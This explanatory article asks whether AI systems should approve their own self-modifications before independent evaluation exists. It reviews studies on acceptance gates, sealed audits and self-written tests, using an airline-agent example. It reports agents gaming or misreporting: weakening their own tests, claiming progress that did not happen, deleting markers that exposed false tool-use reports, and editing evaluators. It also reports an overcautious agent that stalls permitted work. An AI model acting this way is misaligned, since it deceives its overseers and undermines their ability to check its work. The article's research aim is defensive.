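# Whether independent evaluation must come before an AI system judges its own modifications

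## What does it mean for an AI system to judge its own changes?

A self-modifying system is an AI system whose own proposals change how it will behave later. Most current examples combine a language model with a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and program code around the model. The harness can change while the model stays fixed. Such a system may rewrite its instructions after a mistake, store a note for next time, add a tool or, in some cases, train new weights. The choice of which changes to keep can depend on a person, a fixed test or the system's own judgment. It is an open question whether a developer should let the system decide before anyone independent can check the results.

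### The loop

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines a cycle in which the system proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it succeeds, and enters the next cycle in its modified form. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, split the work into four stages. The system first diagnoses its recent failures and chooses something to fix. It then drafts a revision, called the candidate, which has no effect yet. Next, evaluation compares the candidate with the incumbent (the version now in use), and a rule or process called the acceptance gate decides whether the candidate replaces it. Finally, the system installs the candidate if it was accepted and otherwise stays unchanged.

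After an AI system accepts a change to itself, the changed system collects the next failures and diagnoses them using its changed instructions or memory. Accepting a bad change therefore worsens both the system's current behaviour and the starting point for its next proposal.

Surveys roughly agree on which parts of an agent can change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the model, memory, tools and workflow. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) groups memory, skills, tools and context as assets, puts the harness and workflow under architecture, and treats the model separately. Changes to some parts are easier to check than others. An instruction is a few lines of text that a person can read, and restore in seconds. Nobody can read new weights that way, so a developer learns what they do mainly by running the model. Code is readable, but an edit to one module can unintentionally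 disrupt another.

Ordinary training also changes a system in the light of experience. The difference is that people choose the objective and the tests. Pu and colleagues write a learner as h = A(B, E), where h is the policy (the system's way of doing its task), E is experience and B is the inductive bias, a collective name for the choices about how to learn: which data to collect, what objective to pursue, what criteria to judge the result by. In conventional machine learning a human designer fixes B. In full recursive self-improvement the system has an update function U, which revises B and can also revise itself:

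(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here t counts completed cycles and F is feedback on performance and on earlier attempts to improve. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. If the agent adds a line to its own prompt telling it to run the tests first, h changes. If it changes the rule that selects examples for its next training run, B changes. If it replaces the procedure that produces such rules, U changes. B also includes the criteria for judging results, so a system that can change B freely could change how its own results are judged.

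Few experiments go that far. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that edits itself, so that the agent could also edit the code that writes the edits. On Polyglot, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on a 50-task training subset, and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen. The researchers kept the underlying language model frozen and the evaluation protocol fixed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) proposes that a robotic system's own verifier should judge updates to the system's training, and that an independent evaluator should judge updates to the verifier. An AI system can therefore judge its own changes to different degrees. It may write the tests, run them, decide on the basis of the results or revise the rules for deciding, and a developer can allow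 some of these and not others.

### An example: the cancelled booking

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service agent that can look up, change and cancel bookings and pay refunds. Its instructions tell it to settle each request in as few messages as possible. A customer writes that she may not be able to fly on Friday and asks how much she would get back. The agent cancels her booking and tells her the amount, and she complains.

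That night the agent goes through the day's complaints, finds hers, and traces the error to the line in its instructions about sending few messages. It drafts new instructions that require it to state the details and wait for an explicit yes before any cancellation, change or refund. This is a common rule. For example, the airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of agents facing emotional customers, requires the same before any update to the booking database. The draft can still do harm, even though it looks like an improvement.

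A modification may make the agent too cautious. *Meta-TTL* (2026) describes an airline agent whose user had told it to go ahead with a particular flight and had named the card for the refund. The agent still asked whether to proceed. The user said yes and ended the conversation, and the agent never made the change. The remedy was to make a permitted change once the customer had clearly approved it, which is nearly the reverse of the airline's new rule. A loss like this, on something the incumbent did well, is called a regression.

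The rewrite may also drop something, such as the rule that customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, had six models find problems in expert-written instructions and improve them over thirty successive rewrites, without any task results. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 agent tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. Across three benchmarks, the models kept 84.2% of the items they consistently wrote when given only the topic, but 23.1% of those they never wrote unaided. An airline's own refund rules are likely to fall in the second group.

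The airline could test the draft in two ways. The first is an internal testing contract, a narrow, written set of checks that a change must pass. It specifies what must improve and what must not break, and the developer or the system itself runs the checks. The second is an external evaluation platform, which is standing test infrastructure with its own tasks, data and scoring that the system under test cannot alter. The airline or another organisation might run this platform. The figures below are invented.

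| | Internal testing contract | External evaluation platform |
|---|---|---|
| What must improve | In 40 simulated chats where the customer only asks about cancelling, the booking stays untouched | The agent obtains consent in situations it has never met: upgrades, group bookings, a "yes" that answers some other question |
| What must not break | In 60 chats with clear approval, the agent acts at once; refund amounts and the 24-hour rule stay correct | The whole range of the agent's work, including tasks nobody connected with the rewrite |
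| Basis of the score | A script reads the booking log | The platform has its own booking system, and hides its cases and pass criteria from the agent |
| After the decision | The old instructions stay on file for rollback (restoring the earlier version after a bad change) | The same tests allow comparison with earlier and later versions |

If the agent wrote those 100 chats itself, the result would be a self-score, meaning a result on tests that the system wrote or can change. The agent might pass easily by filling the chats with customers who say "please don't cancel anything yet". It could do this without meaning to cheat, since whatever led it to misread the first customer could also shape its idea of what customers say.

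A platform can miss the failure too. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve agents, includes 50 hidden cases for an airline reservations agent. The score depends on whether the booking database ends in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the required facts. A language model also judges whether the agent followed policy, but its verdict doesn't count toward the score. An agent that cancels a booking without asking could therefore get full marks in any case where cancellation was the right outcome.

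*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this example that is already in production. At Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, a customer-service model learns from its own failures by changing its weights. A frontier model from another supplier inspects its conversations and separates the model's errors from faults in tools or instructions. Each candidate model is then tested in simulated conversations, which the company compiles from its current policy and freezes. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer sees the pass criteria, and a refund counts only if the simulated business system executed it, whatever the agent told the customer. To go into service, a candidate must at least match the deployed version's combined score, perform adequately in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, the commercial model it is meant to replace, and get a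 person's approval. Over five iterations, the rate of bad cases in inspected test conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4.

### What "independent" can mean

Meituan keeps the pass criteria away from its agent, but it still owns the test. Buying the inspecting model from another supplier doesn't change this, because Meituan decides what the model inspects and how to act on its findings. People call an evaluator independent in at least three situations: when the agent cannot alter it, when another team in the company runs it, or when another organisation runs it.

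Technical independence means that the system cannot read or change its evaluator, though the same company may run both. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness but is scored in a separate sandbox. The agent's own sandbox never contains the scoring code or the private test data. This separation blocks tampering but does not ensure that the tests are good. Two verifiers written by the operator could be exploited for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Graders can also share the errors of the system they grade. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy on a hidden measure stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

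A separate team inside the company adds people who did not write the change and may have less at stake in it. How much this helps depends on whom the team answers to. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, on the agency's independent verification and validation of software, follows the engineering body IEEE in distinguishing technical, managerial and financial independence. (Technical independence here means that evaluators apply their own expertise; it does not concern what an AI agent can access.) Managerial independence lets the evaluators choose what to test, by which methods and when. Financial independence means that the development organisation does not control their budget. A separate directorate funds NASA's programme, although projects may also pay for services directly. A test team that reports to the airline's head of automation would have neither managerial nor financial independence.

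Organisational independence means that people who do not answer to the developer run the evaluator. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and model access. Evaluators must also have the practical means to run and repeat tests, and to continue their work over time. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent. An outside laboratory that can access the airline's agent only on the airline's terms would have the same problem.

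Most of the experimental evidence concerns technical independence. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares candidate and incumbent using a sealed audit, a hidden test whose tasks and scores the system never sees. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) varies only the gate's evaluator and the feedback, keeping the agent, its tools, its task and its budget the same in every condition. Such experiments can show what happens when the agent no longer makes the judgment, but not whether an outside body would have judged better than the company, because the researchers set up both the agent and the evaluator, and no condition varies whom the evaluator works for.

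Sealed audits and outside operators also address different dangers. A sealed audit guards against an agent that adapts to the test, but not against a manager who picks an easy test, repeats it until the candidate passes, or shelves a bad result. An outside operator doesn't guarantee that the test stays sealed. If a public laboratory publishes its cases, the next version of the agent can learn from them.

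### The two orders

On the platform-first view, an AI system may not approve its own changes for use until an external evaluation platform exists that can test that kind of change. Until then, the system may propose changes and test them for debugging, but people decide which ones to use. On the contract-first view, the developer writes an internal contract for a narrow kind of change, lets the system judge candidates against it straight away, and adds outside evaluation as the system's scope grows to more kinds of change, wider permissions or more customers. In the airline example, a member of staff would decide whether to use the new confirmation rule under the platform-first view, while under the contract-first view the system could put the rule into service the same night if it passed the 100 chats.

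The platform-first view has a weak and a strong form, and arguments for one are often taken as support for the other. The airline's own locked test service would satisfy the weak form, and Meituan's frozen simulation already comes close to such a service. The strong form requires another organisation to run the platform.

The best argument for platform-first is that changes build on each other. If the agent's judgement is faulty, the fault affects which changes it accepts, and those changes shape later proposals, perhaps including proposals about how to judge. A rising score is then weak evidence of improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that when evaluators evolve alongside systems, a new score may reflect a change in the system, the criteria or the test conditions, and that a fixed outside reference helps to tell these apart. A developer who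 saves every version can rescore them later, but by then the changes will have already affected customers. The losses that Guo and colleagues measured show how quickly well-meant rewriting can do damage. But their models had no test results, so the finding supports having some real test before accepting a change and doesn't settle who should run it.

The argument for contract-first is that a platform must test the right things to be useful, and an airline learns many of those things from its agent's mistakes. For example, nobody may think to test whether an agent gets consent until one cancels a booking unasked. Suitable platforms are also scarce. NIST, the US standards institute, has begun one with hidden data and a neutral host, but its three present tasks concern quantum dots, genome variants and public-safety images (*AITE Overview*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that third-party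 auditing of leading AI companies, as it defines the practice, does not yet exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents risk assessment as the work of internal teams, which third parties can complement, but the Forum represents the developers, who have an interest in keeping assessment internal.

A concession from advocates of outside evaluation carries more weight. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) accept that internal testing is sometimes enough. For them, the need for an outside evaluator depends on factors such as how severe and reversible the possible harm is and how much autonomy the system has. Contract-first needs such criteria, fixed in advance, because an agent that keeps passing its own contract gives the airline little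 reason to look further, even when the contract no longer covers what the agent does.

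## Can a system tell from its own tests whether it has improved?

Passing a test is evidence of improvement only if a bad change would have been less likely to pass. Good and bad instructions would both pass the airline agent's easy test chats. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, a July 2026 study, uses this idea to derive a lower limit on how often an acceptance gate must be wrong, then measures what happens when agents write their own tests.

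### The information limit

Let α be the probability that a gate rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. The gate bases its decision on the evidence that the agent can see, such as the agent's tests, their results and the agent's records. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of that evidence when the change is harmless, and P₋ its distribution when the change is harmful.

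Any fixed rule for accepting changes picks out a set of results on which the gate accepts. A harmless change produces a result in this set with probability 1 − α, and a harmful change does so with probability β. The total variation distance between P₊ and P₋, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of results. The gate's accepting set is one such set, so

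(1 − α) − β ≤ TV(P₊, P₋)

and therefore

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

A gate that decides partly at random obeys the same limit, because it is an average of fixed rules.

The distance is 0 when good and bad changes produce identical evidence and 1 when the evidence always tells them apart. At a distance of 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one must be 0.4 or more. Suppose the airline's gate relies only on whether a change passes the agent's test suite, and that 60% of good changes and 40% of bad ones pass. The gate then rejects 40% of the good changes and accepts 40% of the bad ones. An easier suite might pass 95% of good changes and 75% of bad ones. The distance is still 0.2, but the gate rejects only 5% of the good changes and accepts 75% of the bad ones. Analyzing the same results more carefully cannot bring the sum of the error rates below 0.8.

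The limit depends on how large the distance is. If the agent checks refund amounts against a published fare table, good and bad changes will usually give different results, and both error rates can be small. More tests can also help. If each of 25 chats independently has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict, a majority vote will be wrong about 15% of the time. But if all 25 chats rest on the same mistaken assumption, they pass or fail together, and the airline gains little from running more of them.

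The derivation doesn't assume that the agent wrote the tests, so the same inequality applies to an outside platform, whose evidence is just as weak if its tasks have little to do with the change. The study acknowledges that an added signal helps only to the extent that it separates good changes from bad ones in ways that matter in use. The argument for independent evaluation therefore also depends on the empirical claim that systems' own tests separate them poorly. Checking that claim requires a more trusted source of verdicts, such as the reference verifier that *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measures other verifiers against.

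*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds even with plentiful evidence. It treats an agent as a program and a gate as another program that always stops and gives a verdict. Suppose some gate accepted every real improvement and nothing else. A candidate could then contain a copy of the gate, run it on itself, and behave badly if the verdict was "accept" and well if it was "reject". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such gate exists. The same argument rules out a gate that uses random choices and errs at most a third of the time, because a program can work through all the random choices to find the more likely verdict.

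This is a worst case, and it holds no matter who runs the gate. In practice, it gives a developer a reason to keep the gate's code away from the system, although Moser and colleagues argue that secrecy does not remove the theoretical limit. If the gate caps the length of each test and the number of candidates, its verdicts can again be perfect, but only about the score on those capped tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted changes in which every step raises the capped score and lowers the true one.

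### Tests that share their author's mistake

Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat can write tests that fail to separate good changes from bad ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents write programs that check whether a task has been done properly. In one case, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program that mistakenly treated an optional setting as empty when the user left it out, although the documentation gave a default value. The model then tried its program only on solutions that supplied the setting, and every trial passed. The study calls this confirmatory self-testing. In eight of the 16 faulty programs it examined, the agent's trials used only solutions that the mistaken condition already allowed, so more trials of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

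A verifier that starts without the builder's working context may avoid some of these errors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a preregistered study, compared a coding agent's own tests with those of a verifier that started in a fresh context. The fresh verifier detected more of the 46 planted faults, though it occasionally required incorrect behaviour. Using a verifier from another provider did not increase detection, so a company could get the same benefit by opening a new session with the same model. However, that comparison was between model providers, and it does not show whether an independent organisation would choose better tests.

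### Agents that rewrite their own tests

The July 2026 study examined a harder case, in which agents changed their tests along with the program being tested. Each agent was a language model that started with a set of tests and a small, weak program for playing an Atari video game. In each of ten rounds, it read the current code and earlier results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. Seven models each worked on five games, giving 35 combinations.

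The researchers measured real performance separately and never showed the agents these scores. They ran six complete games on each of five hidden random seeds. They also changed the conditions of play, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the previous action.

All 35 combinations ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 gave itself 1.00 on Seaquest but scored 0 points, against 68.4 for random play. Some agents never found a good way to play, and others found one but later edited it away, while their tests changed to fit the new version.

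Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. A self-score is usually the share of tests passed, which is not on the same scale as points in a game. Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where the programs lost by the maximum 21 points, but random play scores hardly better, at −20.7. The agents also could not know how the hidden conditions differed from their own. But an airline's agent is in much the same position when it meets customers unlike those in its test chats, and the airline would get no warning from a high self-score.

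The study then compared six conditions on the game Breakout, with six models and three runs of each. The last column below averages the published results for each model. Random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5.

| Condition | What decides whether a candidate is kept | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing: each candidate goes into use | 9.1 |
| Strengthening only | The agent may make its tests stricter but not weaker | 7.3 |
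| Trivial baseline | The candidate must beat a trivial program | 6.1 |
| Self-test gate | The agent's own tests decide, and the system keeps the old program and tests after a rejection | 9.6 (five models; one ran out of time) |
| Sealed audit | Hidden games compare candidate and incumbent, and the agent learns only "accept" or "reject" | 21.5 |
| Audit with scores shown | The same audit, but the agent sees the scores after a rejection | 15.4 |

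Forbidding the agent to weaken its tests did not help, because an agent can add strict tests of situations that rarely occur. Beating a trivial program is also too weak a test, since a candidate can pass and still be much worse than the incumbent.

The study calls its sealed audit SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The audit is a fixed scoring program with no language model or person as judge. If b is the incumbent's audit score and c the candidate's, the system accepts when

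c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where δ_min is a fixed margin and ρ a proportional one. The candidate doesn't have to be better, only not clearly worse. After a rejection the system restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent still writes tests and can use them to find faults, but they no longer settle what goes into use.

SEAL did better than no protection for all six models on Breakout. In 12 further comparisons on three other games, it did better in nine, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Revealing the audit's scores lowered the average result for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the largest drop, from 35.1 to 12.7, but its three sealed runs differed by about 52 points, so the size of that drop means little. The fact that results fell for five models is better evidence that a numerical score gives the agent a new target.

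These conditions did not all use the same number of candidates, so extra attempts could explain some of SEAL's lead. The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which four models made equal numbers of proposals. Average final scores were 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The self-test gate, which lets the system reject a candidate and keep the incumbent without any outside evidence, therefore achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's gain over no protection. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but without protection the programs then lost an average of 6.9 points from their best version, compared with 0.5 under the self-test gate and 0.4 under SEAL.

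This result favours starting with internal tests more than the study's title suggests. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) builds on the same principle by making a rule change permanent only after validation. But a self-test gate protects the current version only if some candidates fail its tests. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the agent's tests rejected no candidates, while the sealed audit rejected eight. The averages are also unstable. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 under the self-test gate in the main experiment and 19.9 in the smaller one, so a difference of 1.5 points between the two gates is too small to rank them.

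The sealed audit also led the system to accept a worse program in a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, but real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The system then rejected 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit, and so kept the weaker program. An unprotected run with the same model finished at 12.2, not far below the audited run's 13.8.

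*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) raises two further objections. A hidden audit used on many successive proposals needs a separate argument that its verdicts stay valid, since each accept-or-reject reply influences what the agent tries next. A gate that tolerates small losses also does not guarantee steady improvement, because each accepted candidate becomes the new standard of comparison and the losses can add up. If the margin were 5%, ten successive losses of that size would remove about 40% of the original score without a single rejection.

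SEAL gave the agents' evaluator only technical independence. The programs were also small and played games with clear scores, which makes an audit much easier to write than one for customer service.

### When the result lies outside the agent's view

Many real goals have no score that an agent can compute from its own files. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, also from July 2026, gave an agent a website and asked it to increase sign-ups. After each change, a simulator of visitors counted the sign-ups. It based the count on whether there was a clear button to click, the size of the page, the number of steps, and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach.

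The researchers compared three gates over six cycles, with three repetitions. The first accepted any change the agent claimed was an improvement. In the second, a stronger language model judged the change after reading the full files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. The third used the simulator's count. The researchers repeated the comparison on a second task, described below, with a different kind of goal.

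Across the three gates, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the sign-up task, but 56% of its changes did not increase sign-ups. The gate that relied on the agent's own claims accepted every change. Average sign-ups rose from 33.3 to a peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7, 19% below the peak. In one run, the agent's first three changes, which included a clear button and fewer steps, raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial, which all followed common marketing advice but together reduced sign-ups to 91.

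The stronger model was a better judge, but still not good enough. It accepted 63% of the real improvements and 40% of the changes that brought no improvement. The difference is about 0.23, close to the 0.2 in the worked case above, and both error rates were near 0.4. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups. It could read the whole page and estimate its size, but it could not learn from the files how visitors would react.

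The researchers tested this explanation with a task in which success was visible. The page now had to meet five written requirements, such as containing an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors. The gate that relied on the agent's claims still accepted changes that made no progress half of the time. For an internal contract, this suggests that a model can judge whether an instruction contains the 24-hour refund rule, but needs customers' behaviour, or a good simulation of it, to judge whether the instruction prevents unwanted cancellations.

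Telling the agent only "accept" or "reject" worked about as well as also giving it the sign-up figures, with final averages of 110.0 and 113.0 respectively. In this experiment, as in SEAL, most of the benefit came from blocking bad changes.

The comparison favored the simulator-based gate. It accepted only changes that raised the simulator's count, and the researchers judged the results by the same count, so it could not make a false acceptance. They also chose how strongly each feature affected sign-ups and used only one agent model. Real sign-up figures are delayed and noisy, which would make any gate less accurate. The simulator also wasn't always the better judge. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the language model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. Many website owners would agree with that decision.

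The researchers began this work after watching an agent loop run on a real consumer website for six weeks. The loop judged its own progress and accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. When the researchers made acceptance depend on these outside figures, the agent shifted from writing analyses to releasing changes. A single case cannot establish that the new acceptance rule caused the shift.

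### When the system changes the measurement

In the examples so far, the agents wrote poor tests or made unfounded claims, but they did not change the researchers' measurements. An agent that edits its own code may also change what an evaluator measures, as an early self-modifying system did.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Practical AI systems cannot produce such proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with one. In each iteration it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy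 of its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout. Choosing the best agent by its score on a small set of tasks tends to exaggerate progress, and the results on Polyglot show some sign of this. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%.

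The system could not alter the benchmarks or the procedure for choosing parents, so its success is not evidence that self-written tests are reliable. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, and a rule that discarded every weaker version would have ended that line before it produced the agent. A developer can avoid this by keeping weaker versions for further experiments while releasing only the better ones to customers.

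A benchmark score may also be a poor way to choose which agent should make the next changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* notes that an agent's own score can diverge from the performance of the agents it produces. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search by a measure of all of an agent's descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

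In a separate run of 150 iterations, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop false reports of tool use. With long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that all tests had passed when it had run nothing. To detect these reports, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of each real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to 2 points for avoiding false reports and using tools properly.

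One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, because it had removed the markers. The checker could no longer detect the false reports, which continued. The agent had instructions not to change the markers, and it could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues found that such behaviour was more frequent when they did not hide that code. Hiding the evaluator was not enough here because it relied on records that the agent produced. For the airline, a script that reads the booking log is technically independent only if the agent cannot change how the log is written.

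Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents interfere with an evaluator they can edit. The agents had to improve machine-learning models for credit risk, image recognition and sentence sentiment. They could edit any file in their workspace, including the program that computed the score. The researchers could lock the evaluator by computing the score from a clean copy outside the workspace, and they could stop the training program from reading the test data. They tested the agents with neither protection, with each one alone, and with both.

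Scripted attacks succeeded every time when the evaluator could be edited and the test data could be read. Locking the evaluator stopped only score tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only its use, so preventing both required both protections. Ordinary agents, asked only to improve the result, ran 240 times per model in each condition. They tried to alter the evaluation in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Every attempted alteration succeeded when the evaluator was editable, and none did when it was locked. Locking added roughly 25–31% to the median running time.

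The finding about locks is more secure than the figure of one half, because a locked evaluator ignores the agent's version of the score, so tampering of this kind fails by design. The study counts any edit to the main evaluation file as an "attempt", whatever its purpose, although the altered scores did tend to exceed the true ones. The total also combines two designs of agent, which may have behaved differently. Both language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old by 2026, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems. Even so, locking the evaluator takes little effort, and a developer can do it without involving another organisation.

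### A system that judges itself on reserved tasks

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides on its own changes and has had some success. The agent is a 27-billion-parameter language model that does household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in a simulated home described in text. Between periods of work, in intervals the researchers call nights, it studies its records and edits its own weights. One night it found that about a third of its steps achieved nothing because it reached the reply length limit before naming an action. It looked for the cause in its internal activity and changed one part of the network.

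The agent compares each edited version with its current self on the same tasks and random seeds. The software reports any difference within two standard errors as noise. Once a night, the agent can ask for a final comparison on 256 tasks that the researchers withhold until then. It should keep the edit only if the fault has clearly decreased and the share of completed tasks has not clearly fallen.

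The agent kept one edit over four nights. The edited agent completed 45.2% of further tasks not used on any night, compared with 41.6% for the original, a gain of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2). On the fourth night, another edit seemed to increase the number of tasks completed in the agent's practice tests, but it brought no improvement on the reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew it. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion parameters, edited itself without running any tests, and its edit failed on the reserved tasks.

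One accepted edit is a small sample, and the agent worked under favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the tasks, the scoring and the paired comparisons, and they gave the agent no access to the reserved tasks. The agent chose what to test and made the final decision, but it could not make the test easier. In the terms used here, it followed an internal testing contract with a sealed part, and one research group ran all of it. An airline could copy the arrangement without waiting for an outside platform if its staff wrote the test chats and held some back.

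## What do internal testing contracts catch, and what do they miss?

In the airline's contract, 40 of the test chats follow directly from the customer's complaint. The other 60 check that the agent still does well what it did well before. These are harder to choose, because someone has to guess what a new instruction might disturb. Several research groups tried such written contracts in 2026, and the contracts were much better at confirming an intended repair than at catching the damage the repair did elsewhere.

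### Predicting the effects of a change

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, had one AI agent rewrite a coding agent's harness over ten rounds. Both agents used the same fixed model, GPT-5.4. With every edit, the rewriting agent filed a contract listing the failures it had seen, their probable cause, the fix, the failing tasks that should now pass and the passing tasks that might now fail. In the next round, the coding agent attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, twice each. The loop then compared the results with the predictions and undid edits the results did not support. Each edit had its own entry in the version history, so the loop could undo one and keep the rest.

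The coding agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. This probably overstates the gain, because the researchers used the same tasks to guide the edits and measure the result, and they reported the best version. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems not used to guide the edits, the new harness solved 75.6% and the original 75.2%, though the new one used 12% less text. The predictions were very uneven.

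| The agent's prediction | Share of predictions that came true | Share of actual cases that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The task will start to pass | 33.7% (random guessing: 6.5%) | 51.4% (random guessing: 10.6%) |
| The task may start to fail | 11.8% (random guessing: 5.6%) | 11.1% (random guessing: 5.4%) |

The figures for random guessing imply that in an average round about six tasks started to pass and about five started to fail. The agent predicted half of the gains but only one in nine of the losses. Its predictions of gains were better than guessing, but two-thirds of the fixes it predicted never appeared. Luck explains some of the misses, because with two attempts per task, some results change for reasons unrelated to the edit, which no agent could predict. But luck affects gains as well as losses. A likelier reason for the difference is that the agent has just studied the failures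 it is trying to fix, but has no evidence yet of the damage its edit will do.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, used almost the same contract, with one list of tasks that should now pass and another of tasks at risk. They ran it for three rounds in eight programming languages with three models. For each language, 20 tasks guided the edits and 50 held-back tasks measured the result. Because the lists miss most losses, the loop also counts the losses directly when it selects a version:

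selection score = s − 2ρ

Here s is the share of the 20 tasks that the candidate solves, and ρ is the share of the incumbent's solved tasks that the candidate no longer solves. Suppose the incumbent solves 10 tasks, for a score of 0.50. A candidate that solves three more tasks but fails one that the incumbent solved has a total of 12, so s is 0.60 and ρ is 0.10. Its selection score is 0.40, which is below 0.50, so the incumbent stays. The loop may edit this candidate for another round, but it can't select it as the final version.

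One completed contract concerns C++ tasks and the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The original harness solved 10% of the tasks, and 16 of the 18 failures had the same cause. The agent had added its own cases to the project's test files, which prevented the grader from installing its tests, so even a correct repair scored zero. The contract proposed an instruction to leave test files alone and listed 16 tasks that should now pass and two at risk. In the next round the success rate rose to 62.5%. The contract's evaluation recorded one confirmed fix, four missed fixes and no unexpected losses, with the verdict "confirmed". Yang and colleagues call this mixed record typical. The verdict evidently followed the overall score, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent understood its own change.

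The change is also questionable. Software teams usually want new tests with a repair, but the evolved instructions forbid the agent from writing any, even to check its own work. That rule suits this particular grader. The success rate on the 50 held-back C++ tasks rose from 12.9% to 87.1%, but those tasks use the same grader, so they could not expose the problem.

Most of the 24 combinations of language and model improved on held-back tasks. Python did not improve with any model, and GPT-5-mini improved little in any language. The loop returns the original harness unless a later version at least matches it. Yang and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the gain can't be negative, but it holds only for the 20 tasks used in the selection. On the held-back Python tasks, the measured gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was zero or slightly below, within the normal variation between runs.

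### Fixing the expected behaviour in advance

A task score can rise even if the new mechanism didn't do what its author intended. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a behavioural contract that states when a mechanism should act and what an observer should then see, and includes cases where the mechanism should do nothing. Under such a contract for the airline's confirmation rule, the agent should ask for consent when a customer only enquires about a refund, but should not ask again when she has clearly approved the cancellation.

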